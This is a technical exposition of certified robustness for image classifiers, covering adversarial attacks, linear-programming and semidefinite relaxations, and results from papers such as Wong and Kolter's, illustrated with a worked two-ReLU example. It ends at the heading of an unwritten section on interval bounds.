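# Certified Robustness: Training Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees Around Data Points

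## The problem: keeping the label constant around a data point

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that studies classifiers whose label provably stays the same when the input changes slightly. Most of the work concerns neural networks that label images. Such a network takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, its weights and biases, until the labels on a set of example images are mostly right. Ordinary training does not constrain the scores for images close to the examples, so the network can get those labels badly wrong.

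An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gives it the wrong label. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first demonstrating adversarial examples on deep networks. It illustrates this with a photograph of a dog that the network AlexNet labels an ostrich once a pattern too faint for a person to see is added. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced an adversarial example for GoogLeNet with pixel changes of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

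A proof needs a precise definition of a "slight" change. The perturbation set of an input contains all the changed versions that a guarantee covers, and is usually a ball of radius ε (epsilon) around the input. In an L-infinity ball, each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others, so every pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. In an L2 ball, the total Euclidean change is at most ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common L-infinity radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the L-infinity ball as an approximation of what looks the same to a person and leaves richer notions of similarity to future work. The approximation is rough, because a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same but usually lies far outside the ball.

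The margin over a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of that rival, and the predicted label is correct when every margin is positive. If each margin's minimum over the ball is positive, the label is constant throughout the ball. A certificate is a proof that the label is constant over the whole perturbation set of one input.

### The training objective and where it comes from

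Training works on a loss, a penalty that shrinks smoothly as the margins grow. With two classes and a single margin m, the usual choice is log(1 + exp(−m)). Standard training minimises the sum of the losses at the training points xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. To obtain a constant label around those points, one replaces each loss by the highest loss anywhere in the ball:

minimise over θ:  Σᵢ  max { L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

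δ is the change to the input, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest coordinate. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss of the data point. In the two-class case, a worst-case loss below log 2, about 0.693, implies a positive margin throughout the ball, so a proof that the loss stays below this value is a certificate. Mądry and colleagues write the objective with an average over the whole distribution of images instead of the sum. A computer can work with the sum, but guarantees at the training points may not carry over to new images.

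The form of the problem is older than deep learning. Robust optimisation deals with problems whose data are uncertain. It describes the uncertainty by a set of possible values, without probabilities, and requires a solution that works for every value in the set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, trace the surge of interest in it to work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s. The same three later wrote the first comprehensive book on it, *Robust Optimization* (2009). The requirement imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each possible value of the data. Borchers (2009), in his review of the book, describes how it turns the problem, in many cases, into a convex one with finitely many constraints, which existing methods solve routinely. However, Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the robust version of an easy problem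 is not always easy, and that whether it is depends on both the original problem and the shape of the set.

Classification came into this field through support vector machines, which in their basic form are linear classifiers with the largest possible margin. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) start with a min-max problem from earlier work, in which each training point has its own disturbance set and all the points may suffer their worst disturbance at once. Apart from an optional penalty on the weights, this is the objective above for a linear classifier. They found it too pessimistic and proposed a total disturbance budget shared by the training points. They proved that, with this budget and training data that no hyperplane separates perfectly, the robust problem is exactly the standard support vector machine with a penalty on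 the size of its weights.

A perturbation budget shared across data points makes sense for noise, which is unlikely to affect every point in the worst way, but less so for an attacker, who can alter each image by the maximum amount regardless of changes to the others. Certified training therefore keeps the pessimistic assumption that every point can be perturbed anywhere within its own ball.

### The linear case, where the maximum is exact

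For a linear classifier the worst case in the ball has a formula. The margin over a rival is m = w·x + b, where w is the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes. A change δ adds Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ to it. Since the L-infinity ball lets every coordinate move independently, each term can take its own smallest value: δⱼ = −ε where wⱼ is positive and δⱼ = +ε where it is negative, which contributes −ε|wⱼ| either way. Hence

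smallest margin in the ball = w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁

where the L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (For an L2 ball, the Euclidean length of w takes its place.) The loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss with two classes is log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))), and one can train on that expression directly.

The L1 norm also explains why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on its classification. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight has size 0.05, and ε is 0.1. The worst change lowers the margin by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. A change of the same size with random signs typically moves it by about 0.14, because the contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues show the effect on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after the worst change with ε = 0.25. They also note that the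 penalty ε‖w‖₁ is subtracted from the margin inside the loss, so it has little effect once the margin is large enough for the loss to be nearly flat. A penalty outside the loss, as in the support vector machine of Xu and colleagues, still applies however large the margin is.

### Hidden layers, and a network small enough to solve by hand

Deep networks alternate linear steps with nonlinear ones, most commonly the ReLU, a unit that computes max(0, a) from its input a. If every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero throughout the ball, the network is linear there and the formula above applies. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the ball. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of linear pieces, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ pieces, and the smallest margin may lie in any of them. Exact solvers can search through these combinations, but Wong and Kolter (2018),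 in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, judged that they required too much computation to run during training.

The following network has two inputs and two ReLUs, and the methods of the later sections can all be tried on it:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂
a₂ = x₁ − x₂
m = max(0, a₁) − max(0, a₂) + 2.5

The data point is x = (1, 0) and the L-infinity radius is 1, so x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1. At the data point, a₁ and a₂ both equal 1 and the margin is 2.5. Both units are unstable because a₁ is −1 at (0, −1) and a₂ is −1 at (0, 1).

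The true worst-case margin in the ball is 0.5. The difference a₂ − a₁ equals −2x₂, which is at most 2 in the ball. Applying a ReLU to two numbers never widens the gap between them, so max(0, a₂) exceeds max(0, a₁) by at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5. The margin equals 0.5 at (1, −1), where the inputs of the units are 0 and 2. Because the margin is positive throughout the ball, the label is constant there. With the loss log(1 + exp(−m)), the loss is 0.079 at the data point and 0.474 in the worst case.

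That argument relied on a relation that happened to hold between the two units. Networks with thousands of units rarely have such a relation, so we have to settle for approximating the worst-case loss from below or above.

### Approximation from below: attacks

An attack searches the ball for a point with a high loss. Any point it returns is in the ball, so the loss there is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the version that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network as linear, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a linear classifier with two classes, this finds the exact maximum. It also happens to work on the small network. Near (1, 0) the margin is 2x₂ + 2.5, so only the x₂ component of the gradient is nonzero,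 and one step leads to (1, −1).

Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, repeats smaller steps of this kind. It starts at a random point in the ball, moves each coordinate a small distance in the direction of the gradient's sign, returns to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats until the loss stops rising. Adversarial training runs the attack on each batch of images, replaces the images with the points it returns, and updates θ as usual. Training on random noise is a poor substitute. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, networks trained on noisy images still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast-gradient examples, while training on fast-gradient examples reduced the error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%.

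To see how close the lower bound was to the true value, Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses and no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They concede that there may be isolated points with a much higher loss that such attacks would not find. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

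That can happen in the small network if the data point moves to (−1, 0) and the radius stays at 1. Both ReLUs then output zero at and around the data point, so the gradient there is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. It returns a loss of 0.079, though the margin drops to 1.5 at (0, −1), where the loss is 0.201. Random starts help only if they fall in the region where a₂ is positive, which is one eighth of the ball. Twenty random starts would all miss that region about 7% of the time.

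### Why defences kept failing

Around 2018, researchers proposed many defences whose only support was that known attacks failed on them. Wong and Kolter call the result an arms race and cite distillation, a defence that seemed effective until Carlini and Wagner broke it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) provides the most systematic evidence. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to attacks, while leaving wrongly labelled points in the ball. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the conditions each defence's inventors had set.

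The repairs were often simple. Some defences passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative but returns nearly the same image. Athalye and colleagues ran this step as usual when computing the scores, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences when each was tested on its own. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training did not rely on the effect, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, almost exactly what they had claimed.

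Testing by attack can give a figure that lasts, but it is hard to know in advance which figures will. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient, for example that one-step attacks do better than repeated ones, and other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that the gradient was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs do not cover every case and are not a conclusive test. Attacks have meanwhile become more standardised. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the usual tool is now AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard relies on. Ten CIFAR-10 networks that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from that leaderboard range from 43.21% to 70.69% accuracy under attack at radius 8/255. These figures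 are upper bounds, which a better attack could lower. As Athalye and colleagues put it, the attacker needs only one success, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite series of failed attacks can show that. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because these came with proofs.

### Approximation from above: relaxations

A proof needs a lower bound on the margin by which the label's score exceeds each rival's. A relaxation is a larger, simpler set that contains all the values the network can reach from the ball and is easier to optimise over than the true set. Wong and Kolter use a convex relaxation and look for the smallest margin in it for each rival class. Since the relaxation contains every score the network can produce from the ball, its smallest margin is no larger than the true one. If that margin is positive for every rival, the input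 is certified. Otherwise the question stays open, because the point that gives the non-positive margin may not correspond to any actual image. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares a non-robust input robust.

If a method could only show that the small network's margin at (1, 0) stays above 0.2, its upper bound on the worst-case loss would be 0.598. This is higher than the true value of 0.474, but the certificate is still valid. A method that could only show that the margin stays above −0.2 would not prove robustness, although the network is robust there. Certified training uses such computed bounds on the network's outputs during training, so that its robustness can be proved afterwards. In its plain form, it minimises the upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

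Reports on a trained network give up to three accuracy figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that are both correctly classified and certified at the stated radius. Correct classification is required because the label can be constant over a ball but wrong. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and empirical figures.

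The gap between empirical and certified accuracy can range from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 100 points. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, compares two methods on MNIST at radius 0.1. A network trained with TAPS, a certified-training method, reached 98.58% empirical and 98.52% certified accuracy, which leaves six images in ten thousand undecided. A network trained with EDAC, an adversarial-training method, had slightly higher empirical accuracy, 98.95%, but almost 0% certified accuracy. It may well be robust on most of the images that withstood attack, but the verifier could prove this for hardly any of them.

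## Bounding the worst case with a linear program

In 2018, Wong and Kolter published a lower bound on the margins of a deep ReLU network that takes only a few extra passes through the network to compute, so training can minimise the matching upper bound on the loss at every step. They first relax each unstable ReLU, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. They then take the dual of that program, which has almost the same form as backpropagation.

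### The reachable set and the triangle

The adversarial polytope, as Wong and Kolter call it, is the set of score vectors the network can produce from inputs in the ball. The small network with two ReLUs has a single margin instead of a score vector, and its set around (1, 0) is the interval from 0.5 to 4.5. With several classes the set is generally not convex, so the average of two score vectors in it may be one that no input in the ball produces. The ReLUs cause this, because linear layers map convex sets to convex sets.

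Suppose that the input a of a ReLU stays between two known numbers l and u throughout the ball. If both are positive, the output z equals a, and if both are negative, z is 0, so there is nothing to relax. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph of z against a has a kink at zero. Wong and Kolter replace this graph with the smallest convex set that contains it, the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

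z ≥ 0

z ≥ a

z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

Together, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a keep the output on or above the ReLU. The last inequality keeps it on or below the chord, the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. Ehlers (2017) had already used the same triangle in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, but inside an exact verifier that then searches through the on and off states of the units.

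In the small network, both ReLU inputs equal 1 at the data point, and each of the two coordinates can move them by up to 1, so both lie in [−1, 3]. The chord gives the upper bound z ≤ 0.75a + 0.75. This bound is loosest at a = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the bound is 0.75. In general, this largest gap is −ul/(u − l). It doubles if both l and u double, and it approaches zero as either l or u does.

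### One program for each rival class

Once triangles have replaced the unstable ReLUs, every remaining condition is linear. The smallest margin over a given rival is then the solution of a linear program, a problem that minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. For the small network it is:

minimise z₁ − z₂ + 2.5

subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂,

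zⱼ ≥ 0, zⱼ ≥ aⱼ and zⱼ ≤ 0.75aⱼ + 0.75 for j = 1, 2

The linear program reaches its minimum at x = (1, −1), where a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 2. The variable z₁ takes the lowest value its triangle allows at this input, 0, which is also the true ReLU output. The variable z₂ takes the highest value its triangle allows, 0.75 × 2 + 0.75 = 2.25, although the true output is 2. The resulting margin is 0.25, which is positive, so the point has a certificate. The true minimum margin is 0.5, at the same input, so all of the looseness comes from the second unit's chord.

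With ten classes, each image has nine rival classes and needs a linear program for each. One pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST would require solving 540,000 linear programs, each with as many variables as the network has units, in addition to finding l and u. Wong and Kolter considered this infeasible for ordinary solvers.

### The dual as a backward pass

Every linear program that minimises has a dual, a second program that maximises. Any permitted choice of the dual's variables gives a value no greater than the original program's minimum. A single permitted choice is therefore enough to prove a bound, so neither program has to be solved, and better choices give tighter bounds. Wong and Kolter showed that the permitted choices can be written as a network that uses the original network's weights and runs from the output back to the input.

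Ordinary backpropagation starts with the coefficient 1 at the output. At a linear layer it multiplies by the transposed weights, and at a ReLU it multiplies by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same at every stable unit. At an unstable unit, the treatment depends on the sign of the coefficient that arrives there:

- A negative coefficient means that the margin falls as the unit's output rises, so the worst case is a high output, and the chord takes the place of the ReLU. The coefficient is multiplied by the chord's slope u/(u − l), and the chord's constant term, −ul/(u − l) times the arriving coefficient, enters the bound.
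- A positive coefficient means that the worst case is a low output. Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so α can serve as the multiplier.

(Wong and Kolter carry the same numbers with the opposite sign.) At the input, the coefficients form a vector w. The biases and the chords' constants, each weighted by its coefficient, add up to a number β. Throughout the ball the margin is at least the linear function w·x + β, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the minimum of that function:

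bound on the margin = w·x + β − ε‖w‖₁

In the small network, the pass starts with a coefficient of 1 on the margin, and the last layer turns this into 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. The second unit's coefficient becomes −0.75, and its chord contributes a constant of −0.75. With α = 0.75, the first unit's coefficient becomes 0.75. The first layer then gives x₁ the coefficient 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 and x₂ the coefficient 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. So the margin is at least 1.5x₂ + 1.75 everywhere in the ball. This bound is 1.75 at the data point, and subtracting ε‖w‖₁ = 1.5 leaves 0.25, the same value as the linear program.

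Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, instead of searching for the best value at each unstable unit. The multiplier is then the same for both signs, which makes the whole backward pass linear. At (1, 0) this choice gives a bound of 0.75, the best that any α can give, whereas α = 0 would give −0.5 and α = 1 would give 0. The fixed choice is not optimal at the data point (−1, 0), where both ReLU inputs lie in [−3, 1] and the chord's slope is 0.25. It gives 1.25 there, while α = 0 gives 1.5, which is the true minimum.

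The choice of this slope also separates several other methods. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the same backward computation becomes the verifier Fast-Lin when the lower line is parallel to the chord, and CROWN when each unit's slope is chosen adaptively.

### Bounds for the hidden units

The triangles require l and u for every unit. In the first hidden layer, the linear formula gives them exactly, as the value at the data point plus or minus ε times the L1 norm of the unit's weights. In later layers, Wong and Kolter treat each unit's input as if it were the margin and apply the same dual bound, once for l and once with the signs reversed for u. Each layer's bounds depend on those of all earlier layers, so the computation runs from input to output. Because the fixed slope makes the pass linear,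 a matrix can carry the coefficients of a whole layer through it at once.

Loose bounds in an early layer weaken the bounds in later layers. If the only known bounds for the two units of the small network were −2 and 6, the chord would keep its slope of 0.75 but its constant would double to 1.5. The bound on the margin would drop from 0.25 to −0.5, and the certificate would be lost.

Carrying plain intervals through the network takes much less computation, but Wong and Kolter dismissed that method, a judgement that did not last. They had tried it on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, where one output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85. Their relaxation gave bounds close to that range, while the intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47.

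The more precise bounds take more computation because the term ε‖w‖₁ requires every entry of w for every unit being bounded. This is equivalent to passing one extra example through the network for each input dimension (784 for an MNIST image) and one for each unstable unit. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

### From the margins to the loss

Let Jᵢ be the bound on the margin over rival i. The last theorem in the derivation turns these numbers into a bound on the loss. It holds for losses that rise with the rivals' scores and stay the same if one adds a constant to all scores. For such a loss, the worst-case value in the ball is at most the loss of an imaginary score vector that has 0 for the correct class and −Jᵢ for each rival. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, this means

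worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Jᵢ))

In the small network there is one rival, and the bound is log(1 + exp(−0.25)) = 0.576. This is above the true worst-case loss of 0.474 but below 0.693, so it still proves robustness. With more classes, the theorem itself adds some looseness, because it combines the Jᵢ as if a single image could be the worst one for every rival, although each Jᵢ may come from a different point of the ball. This doesn't affect the certificate, which only needs each Jᵢ to be positive.

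Every step, including the computation of l and u, is differentiable, so gradient descent can minimise the sum of these bounds over the training points. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is safer than minimising a lower bound obtained from an attack. A loose lower bound understates the worst-case loss, so minimising it can produce networks on which the attack fails but the worst-case loss is still high. Minimising an upper bound tends to steer training away from networks where the bound is loose, because there it overstates the loss. By this argument, training should tighten the bound as well as make the network more robust.

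### The first trained networks

Wong and Kolter compared ordinary training with training on their bound on four data sets. For images, they used a small convolutional network with 16 filters in the first layer, 32 in the second, and then 100 fully connected units. For human activity recognition from smartphone data, they used a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units. Like most papers of that year, theirs reports errors, so a proved error of 5.82% means a certified accuracy of 94.18%. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent.

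| Data set and radius | Training | Error on unchanged inputs | Error under attack | Proved upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | on the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | on the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activity recognition, 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
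| Activity recognition, 0.05 | on the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | on the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The paper's SVHN results are inconsistent, because its table gives the figures above but its text gives a proved bound of 42.09% and an error under attack of 34.52%.

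For the MNIST network trained on the bound, the error rate under attack was 1.71 percentage points below the proven upper limit. This training raised the error rate on unchanged images by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by more than twelve on Fashion-MNIST. For the ordinary MNIST network, the method could not prove that any test image was robust, although about 18% of them withstood the attack.

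With some random starting weights, training got stuck when the radius was 0.1 from the beginning. The same runs converged when Wong and Kolter started the radius at 0.05 and raised it evenly over the first half of training.

The trained networks suited the relaxation well. The relaxation is exact for stable units, and few units in any layer of the MNIST network were unstable for a typical image. More than half of the units in the first layer and about 90% in the third were off throughout the ball. Many weights were zero, which the paper attributes to the L1 term in the bound.

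On the activity data, the bound stayed tight even at radii where the classifier was hardly useful, so a tight bound does not show that a classifier is good. At radius 0.25, the fast gradient sign method caused an error rate of 64.24%, close to the proved bound of 64.47%, but the network mislabelled 47.66% of inputs even when they were unchanged. At radius 1, all three figures were 81.80%, as they would be if the network gave every input the same label.

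Salman and colleagues later measured how much of the looseness comes from the triangles and how much from the shortcuts in the dual. They solved the full linear programs, including those for the bounds of every hidden unit, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and had been trained on Wong and Kolter's bound at radius 0.1. An exact verifier measured its robust error as 14.45%. The full linear program proved an upper bound of 17.24% on that error, and the dual with its fixed slopes proved 18.32%. For this network, the triangles therefore added nearly three percentage points to the bound, and the shortcuts added about one.

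The results were different for a network of the same shape with ordinary training. At radius 0.03, the full linear program gave an upper bound of 65.70% on the error and the dual gave 75.85%, while the attack found errors on 20.37% of the images. Solving the program exactly narrows the gap between the bound and the attack, but most of the gap remains, and no method that relaxes each unit separately can give a tighter bound than that program.

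Wong and Kolter took about five hours to train the MNIST classifier on one graphics processor, which they estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Exact solvers are too slow to use during training but more practical afterward. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used one to check an MNIST classifier at radius 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the samples and certified all the others.

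### A semidefinite bound for two-layer networks

At about the same time, Raghunathan and colleagues independently trained networks on a different upper bound. They bound how fast the margin can change anywhere in the ball, instead of enclosing each ReLU in a triangle. Their bound applies only to networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks.

The margin is the sum of vⱼ max(0, aⱼ) over the hidden units, where a = Wx and W holds the first layer's weights. Moving in a straight line from the data point to any other point in the ball lowers the margin by at most ε times the largest L1 norm of its gradient in the ball. This bound covers all the gradients in the ball, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the data point, which may be misleading.

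The gradient at a given input is Wᵀ diag(v) s, where diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal and sⱼ is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. To make the problem tractable, Raghunathan and colleagues allow each sⱼ to take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces that combination. They also write the L1 norm as a maximum over a vector t with entries between −1 and 1. The fall in the margin is then at most

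ε · max { tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s : 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 }

This is a quadratic program, because the objective multiplies variables by each other. It isn't convex, and it resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them. The method adapts a well-known semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT. It rescales s to the range from −1 to 1 and collects the number 1, the vector t and the vector s into one vector y. The objective is then linear in the products yᵢyⱼ. The matrix P of these products has diagonal entries of at most 1 and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps these two properties and drops the requirement that P come from a single vector y. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

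On the small network, the quadratic program happens to be exact. The gradient is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂) and its L1 norm is at most 2, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The semidefinite relaxation raises the 2 to 1 + √2, about 2.414, which lowers the bound to 0.086. This is still a certificate, but weaker than the linear program's 0.25. At (−1, 0) the semidefinite bound is again 0.086, while the dual of the linear program gives 1.25 and the true value is 1.5. The semidefinite program contains only the weights, so it does not account for units that are off, or nearly always off, around a particular data point.

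The same property saves work, since one program per pair of classes serves the whole data set. For ten digits that makes 45 programs. A standard solver needed about ten minutes for each, or around eight hours per network, which is acceptable for a single check but not for training. Here too the dual provides the way out. If M is the matrix of weights in the relaxed problem and D is its number of rows, then

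max ⟨M, P⟩ = min over c of  D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0)

where ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. Any vector c gives a valid bound. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore add the right-hand side to the ordinary loss as a penalty and train c together with the weights. Each update needs only the leading eigenvectors of some of these matrices, and a valid certificate is available at every stage of training. In their experiments it was almost as good as one from solving the semidefinite programs fully.

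With 500 hidden units on MNIST at radius 0.1, the trained network misclassified 4.2% of unchanged digits and about 16% under attack, and the certificate limited its error under any attack to 35%. Wong and Kolter's 5.82% looks far better, but it comes from a deeper, convolutional network. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same two-layer shape, trained on their own bound:

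| Two-layer network | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Linear-program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| trained on the linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each method could prove a useful bound for the network trained with it but almost nothing for the network trained with the other method, although both networks held up reasonably well under attack. Neither bound is always tighter, and the figures depend as much on how well the network suits the bound as on the strength of either relaxation. Poor certified accuracy under one method is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile.

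Later semidefinite work has reduced this dependence on training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who developed the two-layer method, present a tighter relaxation for arbitrary ReLU networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). It gave meaningful guarantees on three networks that had not been trained for it. However, the computation such verifiers require grows with the cube of the problem's dimensions, which confines them to small models. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses semidefinite reasoning to derive a linear bound that accounts for how the units of a layer vary together under L2 perturbations, and adds only one parameter per layer. It can verify networks of up to 65,000 neurons, with bounds close in tightness to those of full semidefinite methods.

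### Larger networks by random projection

Later in 2018, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues) made the linear-program bound faster to compute by removing a step whose running time grew with the square of the number of hidden units. That step computes the L1 norm of the coefficient vector w for every unit, which requires all of w's entries. The paper instead estimates the norm without knowing the entries, using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Multiplying the entries of w by independent standard Cauchy numbers and adding the results gives a Cauchy number scaled by ‖w‖₁. The median of its absolute value is exactly ‖w‖₁, so it is enough to send a fixed number of random vectors through the network and take the median of the absolute values of the results. A similar estimate works for the constants that the chords contribute.

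An estimate can fall below the true norm, so the loss computed during training is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. This doesn't affect the final certificates, because one can compute the exact bound after training, when there are no gradients to store. If even that is impractical, a different estimator gives a bound that holds with high probability.

Random projections raised the proved error only slightly. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it was 4.48% for a small network trained with the exact bound and 4.99% for one trained with 50 projections. Ten projections were enough for comparable results, and training with them took less than a minute per pass through the data and under 700 megabytes of memory. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at just over 50,000 hidden units, while the projections handled more than four million in about a second.

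Wong and colleagues also extended the dual network to other architectures. They derived a separate dual for each kind of operation, and a program can combine these duals much as software assembles gradients. This covers residual networks, in which skip connections add the output of an earlier layer to a later one. The dual network keeps these connections but reverses their direction. Batch normalisation, a common training aid that rescales a layer's inputs, works less well with this method. It shifts the units' inputs towards zero, where ReLUs are most likely to be unstable, and they found that it made the bound worse.

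With these changes, they could train on CIFAR-10. Their residual network had 107,496 hidden units, compared with 6,244 in the small network. The proved errors in the table are again upper bounds on the error under any attack within the radius.

| Data set and radius | Network | Proved error | Error on unchanged images | Proved error, cascade | Error on unchanged images, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
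| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 4.99% | 1.37% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 3.67% | 1.08% | 3.42% | 3.18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 43.10% | 14.87% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 45.66% | 12.61% | 41.62% | 35.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
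| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

At radius 2/255 this was a large advance, since the best proved error before it had been 80%. But making the network larger helped only modestly. The residual network has about seventeen times as many hidden units as the small one and took 1,685 seconds instead of 48 for each pass through the data, yet its proved error was less than seven percentage points lower. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the large network did worse than the small one. Wong and colleagues explain that the L1 term penalizes the weights in proportion to ε and drives many of them to zero, so much of a bigger network goes unused. At 8/255 the residual network mislabelled 71% of the unchanged photographs, more than the roughly 53% that Mądry and colleagues' uncertified network mislabelled under attack.

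The cascades in the last two columns are meant to use the idle capacity. The first network trains on all the data, and each later network trains only on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. A new image goes through the networks in order and receives the label of the first one that certifies its own prediction. The proved error falls, by almost ten percentage points for the residual network at 2/255, but the error on unchanged images rises until the two are nearly equal.

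The cascade figures deserve less trust than those for single networks, because certifying an image with one network in the cascade does not certify the cascade's prediction throughout the ball around that image. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image x but the second certifies its correct label, so x counts as certified. The ball around x may still contain an image x′ for which the first network certifies a wrong label, since that certificate depends on the ball around x′, not the ball around x. The cascade uses the first certificate it reaches, so an attacker could change x to x′ and get the wrong label despite the supposed proof. The single-network figures, 46.11% at 2/255 and 78.22% at 8/255 for the residual network, do not have this weakness.

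## Bounding the worst case with intervals

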